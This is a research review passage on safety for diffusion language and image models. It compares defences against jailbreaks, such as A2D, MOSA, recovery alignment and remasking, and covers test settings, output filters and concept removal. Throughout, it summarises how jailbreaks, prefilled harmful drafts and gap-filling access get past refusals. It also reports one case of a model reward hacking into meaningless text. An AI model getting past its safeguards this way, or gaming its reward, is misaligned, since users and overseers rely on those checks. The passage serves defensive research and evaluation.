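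Li and colleagues blame the usual sampler, which keeps the most confident predictions and so discards a refusal predicted with slightly less confidence than a compliant word elsewhere. When they had LLaDA keep predictions at entirely random positions instead, its unsafe-answer rate on one set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) fell only from 24.0% to 20.7%, so the sampler seems to explain a small part of the problem. Accuracy on GSM8K, a school maths test, also fell, from 74.7% to 63.9%.

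### A2D: an end-of-text token at any position

Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to write a complete refusal from a blank response. Jeung and colleagues' method, A2D, instead teaches it to stop from any partly written response. They fine-tuned models that already had safety training on 30,000 examples from BeaverTails, a collection of questions with safe and unsafe answers. Each training step works like this:

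1. Pick a response $y$ and a masking rate between almost 0 and 1, then mask each token with that probability.
2. Set the target for every masked position:

$$y_i^* = \begin{cases} \text{end-of-text} & \text{if the response is harmful} \\ y_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

3. Train the model to predict these targets with the standard masked diffusion loss.

The varying rate exposes the model to harmful responses at every stage of completion, and the random masks cover every position. The safe examples include refusals of harmful requests as well as helpful answers to harmless ones, so that the model doesn't learn to stop everywhere. Jeung and colleagues describe A2D as token-level alignment, but the labels apply to whole responses, so even an innocuous "the" in a harmful answer gets the end-of-text target. The model learns to stop within a harmful response without learning which words make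 it harmful.

The next table shows the average rates of unsafe answers across five tests on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. One test used the plain requests, and the other four used attacks. In the table, "preference training" refers to the variance-reduced method that Zhu and colleagues developed for LLaDA 1.5.

| Model | Before | Refusal training | Preference training | A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
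| LLaDA | 60.2% | 51.5% | 21.6% | 6.8% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 58.4% | 49.6% | 48.6% | 9.1% |
| Dream | 40.2% | 36.4% | 22.7% | 2.8% |

The largest gain came on an attack designed for diffusion models, where LLaDA's rate dropped from 82.9% to 1.3% and Dream's from 84.4% to zero. A2D also remained effective under five different decoding orders. When Jeung and colleagues repeated their comparison with the base model, the gap in predictions stayed large throughout the response, as one would expect if the training had affected the later steps.

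The choice of token affects usefulness more than safety. Training the model to output "the" or another ordinary word instead of the end-of-text token gave nearly the same safety but lowered the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 63.2 to about 55. Models already use the end-of-text token as padding, so repeating it doesn't disturb what they have learned about ordinary words. The drawback is that the user doesn't learn why the answer stopped.

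With A2D, LLaDA lost less than a point on general knowledge and maths and gained 2.4 points on coding. None of the models refused any prompt in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. Of 70 longer harmless requests, LLaDA answered 39 before A2D and 33 after, while LLaDA 1.5 went from 32 to 38 and Dream from 10 to 9. Seventy prompts are too few to establish a change in either direction.

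A2D also provides a warning signal, because the probability of the end-of-text token rises when a response turns harmful. LLaDA 1.5 can check this probability at the leftmost position after one step and stop if it exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, refusals of harmful requests came six times as fast, and the model wrongly refused 1.6% of XSTest. At 0.8, they came 19 times as fast, but the model wrongly refused somewhat more often.

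### MOSA: aligning the middle of the response

Xie, Song and Luo (2026), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, concentrate on positions 20 to 60. Their method, MOSA, uses 3,000 harmful questions and two lists of sentences. The safe list contains refusals that finish with an end-of-text token, and the harmful list contains phrases that continue an unsafe answer. For each question, training picks a safe sentence $s^+$ and a harmful one $s^-$, finds the place in the window where each is most likely, and maximises the difference:

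$$R = \max_k \sum_j \log p_\theta(s^+_j \text{ at } k+j-1) \;-\; \max_k \sum_j \log p_\theta(s^-_j \text{ at } k+j-1)$$

A KL penalty keeps the model close to the original. Training LLaDA took 12 minutes on two processors.

MOSA lowered LLaDA's unsafe-answer rate from 73% to 7%, averaged over eight attacks on one benchmark. The same training applied to the opening tokens lowered it only to 30%. MOSA also lowered scores by 1.5 points on GSM8K, 0.5 on MMLU and 2.4 on HumanEval, a coding test. Xie and colleagues didn't report how often the model refuses harmless requests, which is a serious gap for a method that trains only on harmful ones.

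Xie and colleagues argue that middle tokens matter more for safety than opening ones, because phrases signalling compliance did more harm the later they appeared. Wang and colleagues found the opposite, and their test is better because it used the same phrase at every position. Xie and colleagues used a different kind of phrase at later positions, one that implied the response was already complying, which could account for the difference.

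MOSA could still beat opening-token training even if the opening matters most. LLaDA's original safety training already covers the start of the response, so more training there is partly redundant. Training the middle adds a second place where the model can refuse. A2D extends this to every position.

### Recovery alignment: training from harmful drafts

MOSA still trains the model from a fully masked response. In *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, Yamabe and Sakuma (2025) argue that the model is therefore never trained to return to a safe response once harmful tokens are in place. A masked model can't remove those tokens, so it has to write a safe response around them.

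Their method, recovery alignment, takes pairs of harmful requests $c$ and harmful responses $y$ from BeaverTails. It masks most of $y$ to produce the state $x_k$ that the model would have reached after $k$ steps of writing it, lets the model finish from there, and scores the result:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(c,\,y)}\left[\, r(\hat{y}, c)\,\right], \qquad \hat{y} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_k, c)$$

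Here $\hat{y}$ is the finished response, and $r$ is an existing reward model that scores safety and usefulness. Training uses GRPO for 2,500 updates. The value of $k$ starts low and rises steadily, so the model trains on easy cases first.

Yamabe and Sakuma tested LLaDA by starting it from drafts with different amounts of harmful text already committed and decoding one token per step. The "blank start" column reports training with the same reward and data, but always starting from a fully masked response.

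| Harmful tokens already in place (of 128) | Original | MOSA | Blank start | Recovery alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 17.3% | 6.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 44.0% | 24.0% | 22.0% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 68.7% | 46.0% | 49.0% | 3.0% |
| 16 | 88.7% | 79.7% | 76.7% | 8.3% |
| 32 | 96.7% | 94.7% | 92.3% | 50.7% |

The blank-start column makes this evidence unusually clean, because only the starting state differs between the last two columns. With 16 harmful tokens in place, that difference accounts for a drop from 76.7% to 8.3%. Some of the 50.7% in the last row may be unavoidable, because a quarter of the response is harmful whatever the model adds.

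The training also helped against jailbreaks that only change the prompt. On three of them, LLaDA's unsafe-answer rate fell from 44% to 10%, from 93% to 72%, and from 81% to 45%. With MOSA, the same rates fell to 27%, 78% and 66%, a much smaller improvement than Xie and colleagues had reported on their own tests.

LLaDA's average over eleven capability benchmarks rose from 52.2 to 52.6, but its HumanEval score fell from 22.0 to 17.1. None of the eleven benchmarks tests whether the model refuses harmless requests. Recovery alignment worked less well on MMaDA, a masked model for text and images, which still gave unsafe answers 34% of the time when 16 harmful tokens were in place.

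Starting too late in the response led the model to produce meaningless text. This happened when $k$ rose too far during training, and Yamabe and Sakuma attribute it to reward hacking. A safety reward can favour meaningless text because it isn't harmful. This is one of the few reported cases of reward hacking in a diffusion language model.

### Committing refusals early

Other defences leave the weights alone and change the sampler. Wang and colleagues' method, refusal-aware early commitment, watches the first eight positions during the first eight steps. It intervenes at a masked position when all of these hold for three steps in a row:

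- The refusal tokens' combined probability exceeds a threshold, about 0.6% for LLaDA and 0.2% for Dream.
- It also exceeds the combined probability of a short list of compliance words, by at least 0.1 percentage points.
- At least one refusal token is among the ten most likely tokens.

The sampler then commits the most likely refusal token, up to twice per response.

On HarmBench, LLaDA's unsafe-answer rate fell from 28.8% to 23.3% and Dream's from 10.0% to 5.3%. Under an attack designed for diffusion models, LLaDA's rate fell from 40.5% to 34.0% and Dream's from 26.5% to 12.8%. Two people who checked a sample of LLaDA's answers also found fewer unsafe ones.

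Early commitment thus prevents about a fifth of LLaDA's unsafe answers to the plain requests and half of Dream's. This is less than one might expect if nearly every unsafe answer contained a refusal that could be committed. Many of the refusal signals may be too weak or brief to meet the conditions for commitment, or a word or two of refusal may not be enough to redirect the rest of the answer.

Accuracy on GSM8K and news classification fell by at most half a point. Extending the rule from eight positions to the whole response lowered LLaDA's news accuracy from 82% to 77%, so the narrow window is necessary. Wang and colleagues didn't test harmless requests that look harmful, where a rule with such low probability thresholds seems most likely to be triggered by mistake.

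Unsafe-answer rates from different papers aren't comparable, even for the same model and requests. When LLaDA had no defence, its rate on JailbreakBench under one diffusion-specific attack was 8% in Wang and colleagues' tests, 87.5% in Jeung and colleagues', and 92% in Yamabe and Sakuma's. A2D's near-zero rates alone are therefore not enough to conclude that it beats early commitment.

### Steering and remasking

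Masked models normally can't revise committed tokens, but a sampler can also let them do so by masking those tokens again. Once the first block of text is complete, DiffuGuard compares the model's activations for the full prompt with those for the underlying request alone. If the two differ too much, it masks part of the block again and bans the original tokens from those positions. To make this comparison, a deployed system would first have to separate the underlying request from the text around it. DiffuGuard also mixes random numbers into the confidence scores that decide which positions to keep, beginning at the start of denoising and steadily reducing their weight to zero.

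Li and colleagues reduced the average unsafe-answer rate from 47.9% to 14.7%, across four models and six sets of attacks, by combining DiffuGuard with a safety reminder in the prompt. DiffuGuard alone reduced the rate to 27.8%, and the reminder alone reduced it to 33.1%. The repair stage accounts for most of the reduction against attacks designed for diffusion models, where added randomness hardly helps.

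Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, combine remasking with steering of the activations. They first compute two directions from a collection of jailbreak prompts. The gating direction separates harmful from harmless requests, and the steering direction separates refusals from compliant answers. Generation then runs as follows:

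1. At each step, average the activations at the committed positions and measure how far they point along the gating direction. Call this score $s_t$.
2. Convert the score to a strength between 0 and 1, where $\tau$ is a threshold and $\delta$ sets how gradually the steering comes in:

$$g_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{s_t - \tau}{\delta},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

3. Add the steering direction, scaled by $g_t$, to the activations at the positions that are still masked.
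4. After the first block of 32 tokens, have a small classifier judge whether the response is unsafe. If so, mask the whole block and 80% of the prompt, and generate the block again with steering.

Lee and colleagues compared this with the earlier defences. The table averages unsafe-answer rates over three kinds of attack.

| Defence | LLaDA, JailbreakBench | LLaDA, HarmBench | Dream, JailbreakBench | Dream, HarmBench |
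|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4% | 50.4% | 18.5% | 21.3% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 50.7% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 14.7% |
| DiffuGuard | 33.5% | 39.4% | 42.2% | 43.4% |
| Steering and remasking | 22.7% | 24.9% | 17.3% | 19.3% |

Steering and remasking roughly halved LLaDA's rate of unsafe answers but barely changed Dream's, which a sentence in the prompt reduced more. LLaDA still gave unsafe answers to the diffusion-specific attack more than 60% of the time. DiffuGuard doubled Dream's rate in these tests, although Li and colleagues had found that it cut Dream's average rate from 34.9% to 7.6%. The two papers used different attacks and judges, and neither paper's results explain the reversal, so developers would need to test DiffuGuard on their own model before relying on it.

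The method used about 20% more computation in one test and lowered LLaDA's GSM8K score. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose slightly for LLaDA and fell from 33% to 24% for Dream. But refusal rates don't measure whether answers are relevant, and a model with most of the prompt masked may neither refuse nor give a relevant answer. Irrelevant answers may also account for some of the safety gains, since removing the prompt mask raised LLaDA's unsafe-answer rate under the diffusion-specific attack from 63% to 82%.

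### Whether denoising corrects unsafe drafts

*Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (2026) reports that many attacks made for autoregressive models are less effective on diffusion models, though others still work. The paper attributes this resistance to denoising, which it argues suppresses unsafe text step by step. By contrast, Li and colleagues emphasise that a token that settles early becomes permanent context and pulls later tokens in the same direction.

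In a masked model, predictions for masked positions change at every step, so a harmful draft can disappear before the sampler commits to any of it. Once the sampler commits to a token, that token stays fixed. Repeated revision therefore protects the model only until the first harmful tokens are committed, and the experiments with fixed phrases show how much those tokens can affect the output.

Revision doesn't always make an answer safer either. In the unsafe answers that Wang and colleagues traced, the model usually had a refusal word as its top prediction at some point, then replaced it during further denoising.

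Early commitments don't fully determine the outcome. Lee and colleagues followed tokens whose activations looked harmful when the model committed to them. Even in failed jailbreaks, 64% of these tokens still looked harmful 32 steps later, compared with 80% in successful ones. Since committed tokens couldn't change, the surrounding text must have altered how the model represented those that stopped looking harmful.

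Recovery alignment is stronger evidence against permanent lock-in. It left LLaDA's architecture and sampler unchanged, yet the trained model usually recovered from 16 harmful tokens that overcame the original model's safety training. The original's weakness therefore came largely from safety training that always began with a blank response. Shallow alignment in autoregressive models looks like the same kind of training gap, except that the training misses later tokens instead of later denoising steps.

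Training may also explain much of diffusion models' apparent resistance to jailbreaks written for autoregressive models. In Jeung and colleagues' tests, one such jailbreak succeeded 77.5% of the time on LLaDA and 11.0% on Dream. Both are masked models with similar denoising, so a difference that large probably comes from their training. A fairer way to test whether denoising adds resistance would be to give Dream and Qwen 2.5, the autoregressive model Dream started from, the same safety training and compare them.

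All these results come from masked models, so they may not carry over to DiffusionGemma or Sigma, which can revise the current block. Early token choices should constrain the final text less in these models, which could replace an unsafe word but could also replace a refusal. Unsafe text in a finished block would still be part of the context for all later blocks.

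## Testing the safety of diffusion generators

LLaDA's unsafe-answer rate varies widely between papers, even under the same attack. The papers use different judges, prompts and generation settings. Lee and colleagues generated 128 tokens in blocks of 32, while Mo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrustLDM*, generated 256 tokens in blocks of 64.

These settings matter because, as Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) point out in *DUEL*, the same weights give a different distribution over texts under each rule for choosing which positions to fill. A safety result therefore applies to a model together with its sampler, and a test has to state at least these settings:

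- the step count, which determines how many tokens the sampler draws in parallel
- the temperature, which controls how much repeated answers to one request vary
- the response length and block length, which developers usually choose before generation starts
- the rule for keeping tokens, which decides whether an early refusal survives
- the guidance weight, because stronger guidance also strengthens a harmful prompt

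### How much the settings change the result

*TrustLDM* tests safety, privacy and fairness in LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5, Dream and LLaDA-MoE, a variant that uses only part of its network for each token. The table averages the four models' results under six rules for choosing the next position. The first column covers 50 plainly worded harmful requests. For the second, the model acts as a database manager, and a user asks it for someone's private details. For the third, the model predicts people's incomes, and the score is the largest gap in accuracy between men and women.

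| Decoding order | Unsafe answers | Private data leaked | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1% | 53.8% | 11.1% |
| Left to right | 2% | 51.2% | 16.5% |
| Right to left | 0% | 23.0% | 19.4% |
| Lowest entropy first | 2% | 42.0% | 20.5% |
| Most confident first | 2% | 42.0% | 22.5% |
| Largest margin first | 2% | 46.4% | 17.0% |

The order in which tokens are committed affects privacy much more than refusals of plain requests, where the difference of two percentage points is only about four answers. Mo and colleagues suggest that tokens protecting private data tend to have high confidence early on, so confidence-based rules commit them first. Wang and colleagues similarly found that refusals form in early steps and leading positions.

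The low leakage from right-to-left decoding is misleading. Mo and colleagues attribute it to the poor quality of the text, and a model that writes nonsense leaks nothing. A safety test therefore also has to measure whether the answers make sense.

For plain harmful requests, response length had the largest effect on the unsafe-answer rate, which was about 1% at 128 or 256 tokens and about 14% at 1,024. Mo and colleagues attribute the rise to longer responses giving the model more opportunities to drift into unsafe text. If they kept the default of 256 steps for the longest responses, the sampler also filled four tokens per step, and parallel sampling could account for part of the rise. Changing the block size from 16 to 128 made little difference.

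Mo and colleagues kept the temperature at 0, so the evidence on temperature comes from research on jailbreaking language models in general. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), raising the temperature left the average success rate of a single attempt unchanged but made it more likely that at least one of several attempts would succeed. Suppose 10% of single answers are unsafe. If they always come from the same 10% of requests, sampling ten answers per request still produces an unsafe answer for only 10% of requests. If every request instead has a 10% chance of an unsafe answer on each sample, that share rises to $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$.

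*The Great Pretender* (2026) treats the success rate as sensitive to temperature, and adds that most papers neither fix nor report the temperature. Testers should report the temperature, the number of samples per request and how they combine the samples. For DiffusionGemma, they should also record the random seed, because the random tokens on its canvas vary even at a temperature of 0.

### Scoring answers without exact probabilities

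In many multiple-choice tests, the tester computes the probability of each candidate answer and picks the highest, so the model doesn't write anything. Testers can compute this probability exactly for an autoregressive model, but for masked models they have mostly used the likelihood bound from reward training.

Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, introduced a different score for iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter successor to LLaDA. The tester masks the whole candidate $y$, then reveals its tokens one at a time, always choosing the one to which the model gives the highest probability:

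$$S(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(y_{i_k} \mid \tilde{y}_{k-1}, c), \qquad i_k = \arg\max_{i \text{ masked}} p_\theta(y_i \mid \tilde{y}_{k-1}, c)$$

Here $c$ is the question and $\tilde{y}_{k-1}$ is the candidate with $k-1$ tokens revealed. Nie and colleagues state that this is a score for comparing candidates, not an estimate of likelihood. The candidate influences the order in which its tokens are revealed, which can't happen in real generation.

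*DUEL* gives an exact likelihood for masked models that choose which positions to fill by a fixed rule. The tester replays generation with that rule, puts the candidate text's token in each chosen position and adds up the log-probabilities. This works because only one order could have produced the text.

A two-token example shows how the scores differ. Suppose that with both positions masked, the model gives "New" a probability of 0.5 in the first position and "York" 0.4 in the second, where "Jersey" is more likely at 0.55. The probability of "York" rises to 0.9 once "New" is filled in, and the probability of "New" rises to 0.95 once "York" is filled in.

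| Score for "New York" | Calculation | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood bound | Average of the log-probabilities for both orders | 0.41 |
| iLLaDA's confidence score | "New" first: 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 |
| DUEL, most confident position first | Second position first: 0.4 × 0.95 | 0.38 |

A perfect model would give the same product in both orders, but a trained network's predictions are rarely that consistent.

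The choice of score changes benchmark results. Compared with the bound, iLLaDA's score raised accuracy from 77.2% to 78.5% on PIQA, from 60.2% to 60.8% on ARC-Challenge and from 74.3% to 76.6% on HellaSwag. Turok and colleagues found that DUEL raised LLaDA's accuracy on all six tasks they tried, by up to 9.7 points. These benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, but multiple-choice tests for social bias or dangerous knowledge have the same problem. A switch of scoring rule between two versions of a model could look like a change in the model's knowledge.

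DUEL doesn't apply to DiffusionGemma because the model can replace tokens it has already accepted. DiffusionGemma's left-to-right mode gives exact probabilities, but only for a sampler that most users won't run. Evaluators can avoid this problem by asking the model to write its answer and grading the text.

### Fill-in-the-gap access

Some services let a user supply text on both sides of a gap for the model to fill. Ordinary chat tests don't cover this because the response starts out blank. Mo and colleagues tested gap-filling on the four open models and on Mercury Edit 2, a commercial model. All five refused nearly every plain harmful request, but they became much less safe when the test supplied surrounding text, sometimes even when that text was well-meant. Decoding order hardly mattered for plain requests, but with surrounding text it changed the unsafe-answer rate by up to 27 points.

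Gap-filling therefore needs its own test and published result. The test should include harmless gaps in code, forms and documents, since a model that refused to fill those would be useless as an editor. The test is relevant to open-weight models even if the developer does not offer gap-filling, because anyone with the weights can use the model to fill gaps.

### Where a filter can act

A filter on an autoregressive model can check text as the model writes it, but without the context of what comes next. *FreoStream* (2026) argues that this missing context causes filters to block harmless text on sensitive subjects and to miss jailbreaks. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), annotators marked where unsafe content began in 300 responses, and two existing token-level filters tended to stop the response before that point.

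*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a rule that reduces false alarms by stopping generation only after a filter has flagged $k$ tokens. Suppose the filter wrongly flags one harmless token in a thousand, independently of the others. The rule would then stop 39% of harmless 500-token responses with $k = 1$, but only 1.4% with $k = 3$. However, a larger $k$ also lets a user see more of a harmful response before it stops.

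Other filters check whole sentences. *SentGuard* (2026) caught 89.8% of unsafe outputs within two sentences and 99.8% within six on one benchmark, and its false-alarm rate averaged 7.4% across five benchmarks. ResponseGuard, from *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), interrupted 95% of harmful answers, typically 7% of the way through, but its threshold was chosen to prioritize speed over limiting false alarms. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a filter to predict whether a partial answer is likely to turn harmful.

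DiffusionGemma can be filtered more conveniently, between one canvas and the next. The filter can read up to 256 tokens before the user sees any of them, and can use later words to clarify earlier ones. At the two models' measured speeds, DiffusionGemma generates a canvas in about 0.17 seconds, whereas holding back 256 tokens from Gemma 4 would take about 0.84 seconds. A harmful answer may still run over several canvases, and the user may have read the first ones by the time the filter recognises it.

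A filter can also check the drafts within a canvas, but its accuracy may depend heavily on the sampler. In *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a detector that followed Dream's drafts caught 16% of jailbreaks with blocks of 32 tokens and 94% with a block of 256. Its thresholds had to be recalibrated for each setting to keep false alarms close to 10%. The detector did worse with small blocks because the model committed to stock phrases before the rest of the response had formed.

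Measurements taken at the first step avoid this dependence. The same paper's first-step measure gave identical results at every block size and ranked a jailbreak above a harmless request 96% of the time on Dream and 78% on LLaDA. The detector in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) also reads the model's activations at the first step, and it stayed effective across response lengths and decoding rules without retraining. But the response is still blank at that step, so these detectors can't take into account anything the model writes later.

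Stopping a text generator partway through a canvas saves only a fraction of a second, so reading its drafts is more useful for catching something that the finished text leaves out. Images take longer to generate, so detecting a problem early can save more time.

Google's *Safer and Multimodal* recommends its ShieldGemma 2 classifier as a filter on finished images. *InGuard* (2026) acts earlier by combining checks on the prompt and the intermediate states. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores the predicted clean image with image-safety tools and trains a small probe to reproduce their scores, so the tools don't have to run at every step.

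*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures for the trade-off. Its method, CSTI, compares the activations that guidance computes with and without the prompt at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, and a linear classifier scores the differences. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, step 5 alone caught 88.4% of prompts for nudity and 85.2% of prompts for violence. All three steps together caught 94.5% overall.

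Combining several steps helped more with false alarms. When Li, Wu and colleagues set the thresholds on separate harmless prompts, the false-alarm rate was 15.9% at step 5, 13.5% at step 10 and 10.4% at step 15, but 4.2% with all three combined. On harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, the false-alarm rate was 5.3% for one image model and 8.3% for another, after training on 200 such prompts.

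Stopping after step 15 cut generation time by 61% to 72%. But if only 1% of requests are unsafe, a 5% false-alarm rate means CSTI stops about five harmless requests for every unsafe one. A service with few unsafe requests would do better to finish the flagged images and check them more carefully.

### Removing a concept from an image model

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch off its filters, so some developers try to remove unwanted concepts from the weights. ESD, a method from 2023, uses guidance in reverse. It trains the model's noise prediction for a concept $c$ to match

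$$\hat{\epsilon}_{\text{ref}}(x_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\hat{\epsilon}_{\text{ref}}(x_t, c) - \hat{\epsilon}_{\text{ref}}(x_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

where "ref" is a frozen copy of the original model and $\eta$ is positive. This is the classifier-free guidance formula with a weight of $-\eta$, so a prompt that names the concept now pushes the image away from it.

Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, use reinforcement learning instead. The reward $r$ is high when a classifier doesn't recognise the concept in the finished image. Like Liang and colleagues, they train a critic $V$ to predict the final reward from each noisy state. The policy gradient then weights each denoising step by

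$$A_t = r(x_0, c) - V(x_t, c, t)$$

For example, suppose the final reward is 9. If the critic predicted 6 at an early step and 9 at a late one, the early step gets a weight of 3 and the late step gets 0. Subtracting the prediction makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average.

They removed 20 kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.5, one at a time. In the table, "removed" is the share of images for the target object in which a classifier no longer finds that object. "Retained" is the share of images of other objects that the classifier still recognises. For FID, lower is better. The figures for the other methods come from an earlier comparison on the same benchmark.

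| Method | Removed | Retained | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.2% | 55.8% | 65.6 |
| UCE | 94.3% | 39.4% | 182.0 |
| SalUn | 86.9% | 96.4% | 61.1 |
| SAeUron | 78.8% | 95.5% | 62.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with a critic | 95.4% | 81.6% | 68.4 |

The first column is hard to interpret without the others, because a picture of pure noise would also count as a successful removal. The reinforcement-learning method removes the most but damages other objects more than SalUn does. This is unsurprising, since Vysotskyi and colleagues trained only on prompts for the unwanted concept and included no reward for preserving other concepts.

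They also trained a model to avoid nudity and tested it on I2P, the collection of sensitive prompts. A detector found 40 exposed body parts in its images, compared with 743 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, a slightly older version than the one they trained. Their model's CLIPScore was 30.3, compared with 31.3 for the older version. SAeUron did better on both measures, with 18 detections and a CLIPScore of 30.9.

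Vysotskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the model could learn to fool the classifier or avoid the concept without erasing it. Researchers have sometimes recovered concepts from models after removal.

### Whether results survive distillation

We know little about whether these results hold for distilled models that need only a few steps. CSTI's tests all used 50 steps, and Vysotskyi and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion 1.5.

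There is some reason to expect concept removal to carry over to a distilled model. Surkov and colleagues' results suggest that SDXL and its distilled version share many internal features. Also, if a developer removes a concept before distillation, the student learns from a teacher that no longer draws it. But a student that starts from the original weights may keep traces of the concept, so the developer would have to repeat the removal tests on the student.

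Filters on intermediate states are less likely to carry over to distilled, few-step generators. A four-step generator is already a quarter of the way through after its first step. CSTI needs guidance, so it can't work on a distilled model that runs without guidance. Detectors can also depend on particular noise levels. When Yang and colleagues trained FlowGuard without gradually increasing the noise, its F1 score peaked at 0.78 around steps 20 to 25 and fell to 0.67 by step 49, although the image was much clearer by then.

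### What developers publish

Google's model card for DiffusionGemma, *diffusiongemma 26B A4B it*, covers child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Google tested the model without safety filters and reports "minimal policy violations", few unjustified refusals and major improvements over earlier Gemma generations. Google DeepMind's card for the autoregressive Gemma 4 family, *Gemma 4 31B*, describes its results in almost the same words.

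Neither card gives an unsafe-answer rate, a refusal rate or the number of prompts. The DiffusionGemma card compares the two models' scores and names the sampler for capability benchmarks, but not for safety tests. It also refers to results "across all model sizes", although DiffusionGemma comes in only one size, so it is hard to tell how much of the safety paragraph describes new tests and how much Google carried over from Gemma 4.

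The published numbers for ShieldGemma 2 are F1 scores at the best threshold on an internal benchmark. A service can't use them to calculate how many harmless images the filter would block.

### A test specification for DiffusionGemma

The specification below would allow a direct comparison with Gemma 4. The default settings come from the two model cards, and the other values are suggestions.

| Item | Specification |
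|---|---|
| Model | DiffusionGemma 26B A4B, instruction-tuned, with no external filter |
| Default sampler | At most 48 steps; temperature from 0.8 to 0.4; entropy budget 0.1; stop when average entropy is below 0.005 and the top tokens are stable; 256-token canvas; no guidance |
| Variants, changed one at a time | Limits of 24 and 96 steps; constant temperatures of 0.4 and 0.8; entropy budgets of 0.02 and 0.5 |
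| Comparisons | Gemma 4 26B A4B, and DiffusionGemma in left-to-right mode, both at temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 and top-k 64 |
| Requests | 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones that resemble them |
| Response length | One set of answers that fit in a single canvas, and one of at least 1,024 tokens |
| Reasoning | On and off, with reasoning and final answer graded separately |
| Samples | Five per request, with recorded seeds |
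| Gap-filling | A separate set of harmful and harmless gaps, reported separately |
| Grading | An automatic judge, with people checking a random 200 answers; incoherent answers counted separately |
| Results | Average unsafe-answer rate, share of requests with any unsafe answer in five, refusals of harmless requests, and incoherent answers |

Top-p and top-k limit sampling to the more likely tokens. The number of requests matters because unsafe answers to plain requests are rare. With 1,000 requests and one answer to each, a rise in the unsafe answer rate from 1% to 3% is about three standard errors. With 200 requests, it is about 1.4, which could easily be chance. Sampling five answers per request makes the estimate of each request's rate more precise, but it doesn't replace testing a wider range of requests.

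This specification doesn't cover monitorability. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* recommends separate transparency audits for architectures in which more of the computation is hidden.

The comparisons would help locate the cause of any difference. If DiffusionGemma is less safe than Gemma 4 even in left-to-right mode, the likely cause is the fine-tuning that turned Gemma 4 into DiffusionGemma, and the remedy is more safety training. If it is less safe only in diffusion mode, the sampler is the more likely cause, and the variants would show whether more steps or a smaller entropy budget helps.
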